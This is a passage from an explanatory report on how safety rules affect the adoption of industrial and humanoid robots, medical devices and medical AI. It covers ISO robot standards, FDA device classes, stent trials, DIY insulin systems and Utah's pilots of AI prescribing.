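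The evidence for this is mostly expert opinion, and Tesla is a counterexample. Its service opened five years later than its chief executive had promised, yet it is growing quickly. Riders may not hold a broken promise against a company if the car arrives when they book it. Regulators are more likely to, and Waymo's assurance in July that it was ready for areas with construction can't have helped its case in November.

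## What did safety standards do for industrial robots?

Safety standards gave factories an accepted way to run some robots without a fence. Sales of robots designed to work this way have grown nearly sixfold since 2017, but these robots make up only about one in eight new industrial robots. Humanoid robots don't yet have a finished safety standard of their own, which makes it hard for factories to let them work close to people.

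### Why robots worked behind fences

A traditional industrial robot is a strong, fast arm that repeats a programmed path and can't tell whether a person is in the way. In 1979 a robot at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed Robert Williams, who had gone into its storage area to fetch parts. The simplest protection is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. Fences work well, but they take up floor space, and the robot stops every time a worker goes in to load parts or clear a jam. Fences also rule out jobs that a person and a robot would do together.

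Engineers found two ways to do without the fence. One is to limit how hard the robot can hit someone, by making the arm light, rounding its edges and stopping its motors when they meet unexpected resistance. The industry calls robots designed this way collaborative robots, or cobots, and the Danish company Universal Robots sold one of the first in 2008. The other way is to have sensors such as laser scanners slow or stop the robot before it can reach anyone. These sensors have to be "safety-rated", meaning the system detects its own faults and stops the robot when it finds one. An ordinary camera isn't good enough, because if the picture froze, the robot would keep moving when someone approached.

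The main standard is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 is for companies that make robots and Part 2 is for those that install them. The United States and Canada turned an earlier edition into national standards, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). Regulators, insurers and customers can use a standard to judge whether a factory has been careful, even though it isn't a law. In 2016 ISO added ISO/TS 15066, a supplement for robots that work beside people. It includes a formula for keeping a safe distance and limits on the force of contact with different parts of the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated the supplement.

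### How far away must people stay?

The distance formula belongs to a method called speed and separation monitoring. NIST, the American standards institute, defines it as preventing contact by limiting the robot's speed and keeping enough distance between robot and worker. If someone comes too close, the robot stops. It can restart by itself once they move away, as *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) explains, so an interruption may last only a few seconds. The minimum distance is

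S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop, and travels 0.2 m while stopping. The sensor's measurement of the person's position could be wrong by 0.2 m. The last column shows what happens if better brakes halve the stopping time and stopping distance.

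| Term | Meaning | Original brakes | Better brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
| C | How far a hand could get into the sensor's field before the sensor notices it | 0 (for simplicity) | 0 |
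| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's own position | 0 (for simplicity) | 0 |
| S | Minimum distance | 1.30 m | 0.88 m |

The person has less time to walk, which accounts for 0.32 m of the 0.42 m saved. If the arm can reach 1 m in any direction, the area that people have to stay out of shrinks by a third, from 16.6 to 11.1 square metres, and the factory can use the freed space for something else. Alternatively, it could keep the original distance of 1.3 m and, with the better brakes, run the robot at about 1.6 m/s instead of 1 m/s. A safety improvement can therefore directly increase the robot's output.

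Faster robots need more floor space. With the original brakes, a robot moving at 2 m/s would need 0.8 seconds and 0.8 m to stop, and the minimum distance would rise to 2.64 m.

Better information about the same robot can also save space. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* calls on robot makers to measure and report more fully how their machines stop. Suppose an installer doesn't know how quickly the robot in the example stops with a heavy load, and cautiously assumes that it takes twice the actual time and distance. The minimum distance becomes 2.14 m, including 0.84 m added only because nobody has published the data. Publishing it would let the factory prove that the shorter distance is safe and save that space, though it wouldn't make anyone safer.

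The safety distance also depends on the standard's figure for how fast people move. ISO 13855, a more general standard on safety distances for machines, uses 2 m/s in some cases, according to Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*. At that speed, the distance in the original example would be 1.5 m.

### Gentle robots are slow

A cobot that limits its force can work right next to someone, but it has to move slowly. A simple model of a collision shows why. Treat the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring with stiffness k. The spring has to absorb the energy of the impact, so

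½mv² = F²/2k, which gives v = F/√(mk)

Here v is the robot's speed, F is the greatest force on the body, and m is the product of the person's and the robot's masses divided by their sum. If F has a fixed limit, a heavier robot must move more slowly.

Suppose the force limit for the chest is 280 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the person's upper body has a mass of 40 kg. A robot with a moving mass of 15 kg, including its load, may then move no faster than 0.54 m/s. With a moving mass of 200 kg, the speed limit is 0.31 m/s. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, therefore says in *How Robots Work Alongside Humans* that cobots aren't currently suitable for processes that need high speeds and heavy loads.

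How much this reduces output depends on how often people are nearby. In a hypothetical job, each cycle requires 2 m of movement and 3 seconds of gripping and placing. A cobot moving at 0.5 m/s needs 7 seconds per cycle and completes 514 cycles an hour. A traditional robot moving at 2 m/s needs 4 seconds and completes 900. If sensors stop the traditional robot whenever someone comes close, it still produces more than the cobot unless people are close more than 43 per cent of the time.

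A cobot therefore makes most sense where a person is almost always within reach. Elsewhere, a fast robot with laser scanners or safety mats may be better, and IFR recommends this for jobs where people need to step in but speed and payload still matter. Better brakes reduce that robot's minimum distance, so people interrupt it less often.

### Assessing each installation

A robot's safety depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. A cobot that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a knife or a sheet of metal. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2011 edition left readers to infer that the rules covered the parts a robot handles, its intended use and its safeguards, while the 2025 revision lists them. A contributor to the revision says that "clarity evens the playing field", because buyers can compare suppliers that all meet the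 same requirements.

Meeting the standards can take considerable work. Part 2 of the new standard is 223 pages long, according to ISO (2025). COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* explains how to test whether a robot arm with laser sensors keeps its distance from people. The test requires a high-speed, high-resolution camera and covers only one hazard. The user must already have assessed the risks of the whole system.

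This cost is higher per robot for companies with few identical stations. Suppose a cobot costs $40,000 and assessing its installation costs $10,000. For a workshop with one cobot, the assessment adds 25 per cent to the price. A carmaker that installs 100 identical stations might do most of the work once, at about $100 a robot. IFR thinks cobots particularly suit companies that make small batches and often change what they produce. Those companies have the fewest identical stations and may need to reassess the cobot each time they give it a new job.

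The revision divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety systems, and adds a maximum-force test for Class I robots, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. Small, weak robots may then avoid some of the requirements meant for strong ones.

A shortage of engineering skills may hold back most buyers more than safety costs do. Müller (2025) says in *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's annual statistical report, that the wide range of engineering skills needed to install a robot often prevents companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, from adopting robots. These companies depend on specialist installers, who are "quite often the bottleneck". This is the federation's judgement, not a finding from a survey of buyers, and a trade body would rather blame a shortage of installers than its members' products. But it is plausible, because installers have to design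 the gripper, set up the cameras and fit the robot into the production line as well as handle safety. If installers are scarce, buyers may have to wait for even a cheap safety assessment.

Müller also blames "overregulation and high costs" for making the European Union less attractive to manufacturers. European installations fell by 8 per cent in 2024, while Asia's rose by 5 per cent. Robot safety standards don't explain that gap well, because ISO 10218 is international. Installations also fell in the Americas, by 10 per cent. Müller attributes much of Europe's trouble to its car industry.

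### One new robot in eight

IFR's figures, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents them, show how cobots and traditional robots have sold.

| Year | Cobots installed | Traditional robots installed | Cobots as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,000 | 389,000 | 2.8% |
| 2020 | 26,000 | 363,000 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 58,000 | 495,000 | 10.5% |
| 2023 | 57,000 | 484,000 | 10.5% |
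| 2024 | 65,000 | 477,000 | 12.0% |

(Stanford HAI's text gives the 2024 share as 13.6 per cent, but that is the ratio of cobots to traditional robots.)

Cobots made up 38 per cent of the growth in yearly installations between 2017 and 2024. Installations of traditional robots grew by 23 per cent over the same period and have fallen since 2022. In 2025 factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds, and the number in use reached 5 million, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

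These figures are consistent with the claim that safety engineering speeds deployment, since a robot that needs no fence can go into places where a fenced one won't fit. But cobots are also easier to program. With some models, a worker can teach the robot a task by moving its arm by hand, which matters a lot to a company without engineers. IFR says many companies use cobots for jobs in which nobody works directly with the robot, so some of them probably choose cobots more for convenience than for safety.

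It is even harder to credit the standards separately from the engineering. Companies were selling cobots eight years before ISO/TS 15066 appeared, so the detailed rules weren't necessary to start the market. They may have helped it grow by giving cautious factory managers a way to show that an installation was acceptable. The best evidence would be a jump in sales after 2016, but this series begins in 2017, so there are no earlier figures to compare.

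### What happened when inspectors called

There is better evidence about workplace safety rules in general. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that California's safety regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Random selection avoids a problem with the robotaxi comparisons, where the careful companies may also have been richer or better run.

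Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the companies' chances of survival. This is evidence against the view that safety enforcement generally destroys jobs, although a study of this size could miss a small effect.

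The study provides little evidence about robots. It didn't measure whether inspections changed how many machines companies bought. Both groups had to follow the same rules, so comparing them shows the effect of inspections but not what the rules themselves cost. A factory that gave up on a robot because the safety requirements looked too difficult would have done so whether or not an inspector came. Researchers could offer free safety assessments to randomly selected factories and see whether those factories installed more robots than the rest.

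### Robots that fall over when switched off

Cutting the power to an ordinary robot arm is a simple fail-safe because its brakes lock and hold it in place. A two-legged humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls when the power is cut, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

If the arm in the original example were replaced with a humanoid 1.7 m tall that could topple in any direction, the stopping distance would rise from 0.2 m to as much as 1.7 m. The distance formula would then give a minimum distance of at least 2.8 m instead of 1.3 m, even without counting the extra time that a fall takes. Humanoids are attractive because they fit into places designed for people, but few of those places have almost 3 m of empty floor on every side.

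Existing standards don't cover industrial robots that move around and balance themselves. IEEE (2025), an engineers' organisation that writes standards, points out that most standards assume a robot is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless factory trucks excludes machines that balance themselves, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial settings. Researchers haven't filled the gap either. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards, which lagged behind the technology.

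The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. Work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that sits on the working group. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft.

The missing standard has probably delayed humanoids' work in the same space as people, since it hasn't kept them out of workplaces altogether. Companies were already using self-balancing robots, according to ISO's proposal. One way around the problem is to return to fencing robots off from people. In 2024 Agility Robotics put its humanoid, Digit, to work in a Georgia warehouse, in an area separate from the human staff. Another is to mount a humanoid's upper body on a wide, heavy base with wheels, which stays upright without power but can't climb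 stairs. According to *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), some humanoids are now leaving fenced areas before the standard is ready.

Nobody can say how many more humanoids would be at work if the standard existed, because humanoids also have other problems. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* says they need to match the cycle times of industrial machines. A humanoid that works too slowly won't sell well even with a safety certificate. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that reflections and dust can confuse humanoids' sensors and that long shifts strain their parts.

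China is writing its own standards for humanoid robots while it expands production. Its government wants the capacity to deploy about 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, and has proposed at least 100 standards by 2028. The first six national standards take effect on April 1, 2027. E Lei is in charge of standards at the Beijing innovation centre that led the drafting of the part on movement. E told Beijing Daily (*从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, 2026) that older industries usually started mass production and added standards later, whereas this time the authorities wanted to guide companies early. E also hopes that common interfaces will make parts cheaper and that clear safety limits will help open more workplaces to the robots.

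Most of the published requirements are about whether the robot can do its job. It should walk at 1 m/s or faster on flat ground, pick up rigid objects in at least 90 per cent of attempts and fragile ones in 85 per cent, and update its estimate of its posture 200 times a second. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports an international standard for legged robots that also tests how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. Such tests have some safety value, since a robot that walks well falls less often, but they don't show what happens to a bystander when it does fall.

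The Chinese rules also recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, about half a strolling pace. Beijing Daily calls this a "red line" for safety, but it is only a recommendation. The limit would make it less dangerous for a robot to walk into someone, but it does little about falls. If a rigid robot 1.7 m tall toppled freely, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, 14 times the recommended limit.

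E predicts that humanoids will take off in some uses between 2028 and 2030. The international ISO standard for stopping them safely isn't due until mid-2028, so if the earlier date is right, the robots may start to spread before the standard is finished.

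## Do approval rules for medical devices delay them or win them users?

Approval rules can both delay medical devices and win them users, and which effect is larger depends largely on how much doctors still have to learn about a device. Heart stents reached American hospitals about 10 months later than European ones because of longer clinical trials, but the trial results probably led doctors to use stents more. When the FDA relaxed its rules for older devices, companies invented more, and injuries didn't clearly rise. There is less evidence about devices that act without a clinician. Some people with diabetes built their own insulin systems before the FDA had approved one, while an approved AI that diagnoses eye disease has attracted few users.

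### Three classes of risk

Congress gave the FDA broad authority over medical devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured several thousand women. The agency sorts devices into three classes.

| Class | Risk | Examples | What the company usually has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Elastic bandages, ventilator tubing | Register its facility |
| II | Moderate | Infusion pumps, soft contact lenses | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, mostly through laboratory tests |
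| III | High | Heart stents | Prove that the device is safe and effective, generally in a clinical trial |

The industry calls the Class II route a 510(k), after a section of the law. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies, in which the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for a Class III device. Companies with a grievance against the FDA may have been more likely to answer, so the true averages could be lower.

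A new kind of device has no existing equivalent, so it starts in Class III. Since 1997, its maker has been able to request a lower class through the De Novo route by showing that less demanding controls are enough to make it safe. Later devices of the same kind can then use the 510(k) route.

The equivalence test can discourage improvements. Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022) argues that device makers often avoid the latest technology because it would make their product too different from the old one, so patients get devices that are less safe and cost more to make. The FDA could reply that it lets the new device skip a large trial because of the old one's record.

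### Going first takes longer

A company that invents a new kind of high-risk device waits longer for approval than the company that follows it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that pioneers spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the follower. Stern estimates that the extra wait costs at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

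According to *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, the approval delay uses up 16 to 21 per cent of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. Companies short of money seem to respond by letting others go first. They make up a 25 to 52 per cent smaller share of pioneers than of followers.

Stern found that approval times had little to do with how new the technology was, and that they fell when the FDA published clear guidelines for a type of device. Much of the pioneer's extra wait therefore seems to be spent finding out what evidence the FDA will accept, rather than giving the FDA time to understand a new technology. That part of the delay comes from compliance, and removing it needn't make any patient less safe.

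Most of the time spent on testing would remain even if the rules were clearer. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) examined 27 devices that the FDA had given priority review because they addressed an unmet medical need. Their main trials lasted a median of three years.

### Stents in Europe and America

A stent is a small mesh tube that a doctor places in a narrowed heart artery to keep it open. Between 2004 and 2013, American doctors could choose from an average of 11 models, while European doctors could choose from 39. Stents sold in both markets went on sale in Europe an average of 10 months earlier, or 17 months earlier for the more advanced stents that release a drug.

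European rules required makers to show that a stent was safe and performed as intended, while the FDA also required proof that it was effective. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, collected the published trials. The median stent had been tested on 280 trial patients before it went on sale in Europe, and on 1,313 before it did in the United States. Recruiting those patients took up most of the extra time needed to reach the US market.

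To find out whether doctors valued the extra evidence, Grennan and Town compared stents in Europe whose makers were also running trials for American approval with stents whose makers were not. European doctors could follow the trial results as they came out. Over two years, use of the stents with trials grew about 2.7-fold, measured against the number of examined patients who received no stent, while use of the others grew about 1.6-fold. We would expect this if doctors were learning from the trials, but the difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

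Trials can also make a product lose users. Johnson & Johnson acquired a new stent called CoStar that had done well in small early studies. The full American trial showed that CoStar was less effective than existing stents, and CoStar's share of the European market collapsed.

Grennan and Town then built a model of how doctors choose. A doctor values a stent at its expected quality minus a penalty for uncertainty, (ρ/2)σ², where σ measures how unsure the doctor is about the stent's quality and ρ measures how much the doctor dislikes being unsure. With their estimates, uncertainty depends on testing as follows:

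1/σ² = 10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6T

The first number represents what doctors know about new stents in general, and the second represents what they learn from the testing that Europe requires. T is the number of months of further trials. Each month adds the same amount to 1/σ², so σ falls by less each month. The first extra year cuts σ from 0.19 to 0.14, and the second cuts it only to 0.12.

| Testing before sale | Examined patients who receive a stent |
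|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| What Europe requires | 24.0% |
| 6 more months | 26.4% |
| 12 more months | 27.9% |
| 18 more months | 29.0% |
| 24 more months | 29.7% |

By this estimate, the testing that Europe requires nearly doubles the use of stents, and another year of trials raises it by a further sixth. This evidence that testing wins users is more direct than the evidence from robotaxis or factory robots. However, the model holds prices and the choice of products fixed, and no market in the study had untested stents, so the first row of the table is the least certain.

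Longer trials also make patients wait for new stents, and some companies decide that a trial isn't worth the money. Taking both effects into account, Grennan and Town found that the best policy was to require 16 or 17 more months of trials than Europe did, which is close to what the FDA required in practice. Europe would have gained 4 to 6 per cent in total value to patients and makers by testing that much. The gain shrinks to 1 to 3 per cent after allowing for what European doctors already learned from American trials at no cost to Europe.

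These results apply to stents and may not hold for other devices. If trials cost five times as much, and companies dropped products that couldn't cover that cost, the best policy would be no extra testing. Stents in both markets went through basic safety testing, so the study can't measure the value of that testing. It also leaves out devices that nobody tried to invent because approval looked too expensive.

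Grennan and Town also found that doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use. Nobody in Europe systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and what happened afterwards. This is a problem for Wildavsky's view that people make things safe mainly by using them, because use teaches doctors little if nobody records the results. If ordinary use taught doctors as much as trials do, at no extra cost, the best policy would require no trials beyond Europe's, and total value would rise by 15 to 18 per cent. Robotaxis are closer to that ideal because their computers can record every mile.

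Europe has since tightened its rules. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the new system, the claim that it delays innovation rested until recently on companies' own accounts. The review describes a 2026 model in which approval uses up part of a device's patent term. In that model, three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13 per cent. This suggests the delay matters to companies, but the size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions.

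### When the FDA relaxed its rules

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower risk class. Rogers treated these moves as natural experiments, comparing the devices that moved with similar ones that didn't. Companies could rarely predict the timing. The FDA's 1994 decision on soft contact lenses, for example, took nearly a decade.

The FDA moved twelve kinds of device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Afterwards, companies filed 140 to 337 per cent more patents and applications for new devices, depending on the comparison group. The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* puts the increase at 15 patents a year from a base of 8, and 2.3 new devices a year from a base of 0.5.

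The companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their applications by about 850 per cent, and the most experienced by about 50 per cent. Like Stern's results, this suggests that approval costs deter newcomers more than established companies.

Serious injuries didn't change consistently after these moves, although Rogers's preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations may have risen. More surprisingly, when devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent compared with what Rogers would have expected without the change. The price of medical procedures using these devices fell by 32 per cent, though a different way of matching devices to procedures gives a drop less than half as large.

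Rogers thinks liability is the main reason injuries fall when the FDA loosens its rules. In the 1990s, many companies could defend themselves in court by pointing out that the FDA had cleared their Class II device. They lost that defence when the device moved to Class I, so they had more to gain from preventing injuries. Safety improved more at large companies, which can't escape a big damages award as easily by going bankrupt. When the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, after their makers had already lost the defence, safety didn't change.

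The age of the technology also matters. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II starts to reduce the share of reported problems that are serious once the device has existed for about 30 years. For a move from Class II to Class I, that point comes after about 63 years. By then engineers know most of the ways the device can fail, and a new review is unlikely to find another.

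The FDA relaxed the rules for devices that it already considered fairly safe, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the agency did the same for a dangerous one. Rogers counts patents, products and companies, and many new products can enter a market without more patients being treated.

### Lawsuits that helped and lawsuits that hurt

Rogers's explanation depends on lawsuits making companies more careful, but lawsuits can also make companies leave the market. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with such implants. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Implants were a small part of these large suppliers' business, and many stopped selling to implant makers.

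In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) measured the effect on other implants, such as heart valves and artificial joints. Patents for them fell by 36 per cent relative to patents for non-implant devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patents recovered four or five years later. The recovery supports liability as the explanation, though other things could have changed in that time.

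Fear of accidents had the opposite effect on scanners. In October 2009 the FDA announced that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients about eight times the expected dose of radiation during CT scans of the brain. Other cases followed and drew heavy press coverage. According to Galasso and Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, companies responded by inventing ways to reduce the risk, and the number of new products rose. It rose even though the FDA became much slower to approve radiation scanners, as they show in *Online Appendices* (2020).

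A third study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During a mass lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, a company was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. It didn't cut back in other categories or file fewer patents, and its applications recovered soon after the case ended. Products that companies introduced during or after a lawsuit were less likely to be involved in deaths and injuries than earlier ones.

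Approval can protect a company from these lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a Class III device blocks many claims under state law, and Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over such devices then fell. A demanding approval process may therefore give a company some legal protection as well as evidence to show doctors, but injured patients lose a way to get compensation.

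### How can all of these results be true?

The studies look at devices of different ages. A trial is worth the delay when doctors are unsure how good a device is and have no quicker way to find out. That was true of stents, which the United States had only used since 1994, and especially of drug-releasing stents, which arrived in 2003. In Grennan and Town's model, if new stents had varied half as much in quality, the best policy would have been at most one month of extra trials instead of 16 or 17. The older devices Rogers studied probably resemble that case of less variation, so companies could skip the review without depriving doctors of much information.

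The studies also measure different things. Europe's lighter rules gave doctors more than three times as many stents to choose from, but Grennan and Town concluded that patients would have gained from more testing. An approval rule can reduce the number of products while increasing the number of people who use them.

The lawsuits had different effects because the companies had different options. DuPont didn't design Vitek's implants, so its easiest way to avoid another lawsuit was to stop supplying the material. The scanner makers could redesign their scanners, and they couldn't stop selling them without giving up the business.

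In nearly all of these cases, a clinician chose the device and decided when to use it. A device that acts by itself gives a doctor less chance to notice a mistake, which should make testing before launch more valuable. But it can record everything it does, so its makers can learn more from its use than they could from the use of a stent.

### The patients who didn't wait

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, so they have to take it for life. Too little insulin lets blood sugar rise, which damages the body over years and can quickly become an emergency. Too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. An automated system combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that reads the sensor every five minutes and adjusts the dose. It can make 288 decisions a day, many while the wearer is asleep.

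In December 2013, Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand built a system to adjust her insulin automatically. Companies had been working on such systems for years. Lewis and Leibrand published their design in 2015 under the name OpenAPS. The FDA approved the first commercial system of this kind, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. Thousands of people eventually built their own systems, and many adopted the slogan "We are not waiting".

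Their early systems depended on a safety flaw in some old Medtronic pumps, which accepted radio commands from other devices. This let a home-made controller run the pumps, but it could also have let an attacker do so, and Medtronic recalled them in 2019. The same year, the FDA warned patients against unauthorised systems after one user needed treatment for an insulin overdose.

Good evidence about the home-made approach came much later. In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, Burnside and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 97 children and adults to an automated system using the OpenAPS program or to a sensor and pump without automation. After six months, the automated group spent about 3 hours and 20 minutes more each day with their blood sugar in the target range than the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points. Neither group had a severe episode of low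 blood sugar.

The early builders probably gained from not waiting, but they couldn't have known this in 2013. They were also unusual because they understood the software and took most of the risk themselves, whereas a robotaxi company also exposes pedestrians. Their story shows that some people won't wait for a slow approval process and will use an untested device without the safeguards that a company would have to provide.

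The FDA then made approval easier by reviewing the system's parts separately. Medtronic's 670G was a single Class III product, so replacing its sensor with another company's would have required a new approval. Between March 2018 and December 2019, the FDA used the De Novo route to create Class II categories for sensors, pumps and dosing programs that can work with one another. It set requirements for each, such as how accurate a sensor must be. Three sensors, three pumps and three programs can form 27 systems, but the FDA has only nine parts to review. Someone still has to check that the parts communicate properly.

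Makers of later products could use the 510(k) route and knew in advance what the FDA wanted, an approach Stern's results would support. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a dosing program that grew out of an app patients had written. But the program needed a pump, and the first pump to run it didn't go on sale until 2025.

### An AI that makes the diagnosis

Diabetes can also damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. On April 11, 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI to screen for a disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

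Its developers tested it on 900 patients at 10 doctors' offices. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports that it caught 87 per cent of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the rest. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 have the disease, it would find 87 of them, miss 13, and send about 80 healthy people to a specialist.

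Few doctors' offices bought AI screening for diabetic eye disease. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2023) found 15,097 claims for it between January 2018 and June 2023, compared with 67,306 for an AI tool that helps doctors assess heart disease. The claims data don't cover every American patient, but even ten times as many screenings would be about 150,000 in more than five years. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, and most should have their eyes checked every year or two.

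Price and convenience probably explain much of this. An office has to buy a special camera and train someone to use it, and American insurers had no standard billing code for the test until 2021. Insurance claims for the test were also concentrated in richer, urban areas and around teaching hospitals, although AI screening would be most useful where specialists are scarce.

Epic's sepsis tool, by contrast, spread widely without FDA clearance because it came with record-keeping software that hospitals already used. Approval let IDx-DR onto the market and gave doctors some reason to trust it, but didn't make the test cheap or easy to fit into an appointment.

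### Changing the software after approval

AI developers can improve a model by training it on new data, but a significant change to an approved device normally requires a new application. Suppose a company improves its model every six months and each review takes five months. On average, the version that patients use will be eight months old, compared with three if the company could release each version immediately. If a new version corrects dangerous mistakes, the review leaves patients exposed to them for five more months.

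In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and how they could affect the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another application, provided they pass the tests. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

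Approving planned changes in advance should speed up improvements without letting companies change whatever they like. It works less well for changes nobody foresaw. It also depends on the quality of the tests, since the FDA no longer examines each new version before patients receive it.

Recalls suggest that many AI devices are authorised on thin evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common problems were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning no published evidence of how they performed on patients. The 510(k) route, which most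 AI devices take, often doesn't require clinical validation.

Missing validation may have caused some of these recalls, but the study can't prove it. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls, perhaps because their products had more users to notice faults. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare validated and unvalidated devices with similar numbers of users. If validation does prevent early recalls, it could delay a launch but save the company time afterwards, as a year of safety work could for the robotaxi firms.

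### Utah lets an AI prescribe

Utah has begun testing AI that prescribes drugs, starting with cases where a mistake is unlikely to do much harm. In December 2025 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The trial excluded painkillers, injectable drugs and ADHD drugs, and a human doctor had to have written the first prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also forbids the AI to change a patient's treatment.

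In October 2026 the state went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and that the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. In a form of staged release, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

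It is less clear who pays if the AI makes a mistake. The health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether a company like Doctronic is as responsible as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI and, according to Drug Topics (2026), has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for any problems the AI causes. As with the scanner makers, that puts the cost on a company that can improve the software, and it gives pharmacists and patients a reason to accept the software.

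The reviews will probably reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI wrote a harmful prescription for one patient in 200, and the physicians recognised every such case, they would have a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one among the first 100 patients and a 92 per cent chance among the first 500. If the rate were one in 1,000, they would probably find none among the first 500. Physicians checking 50 patients a week would then need about 20 weeks, on average, to find the first case. Such a check may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be a weak safeguard for a drug that can kill.

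## What decides how much companies let AI agents do?

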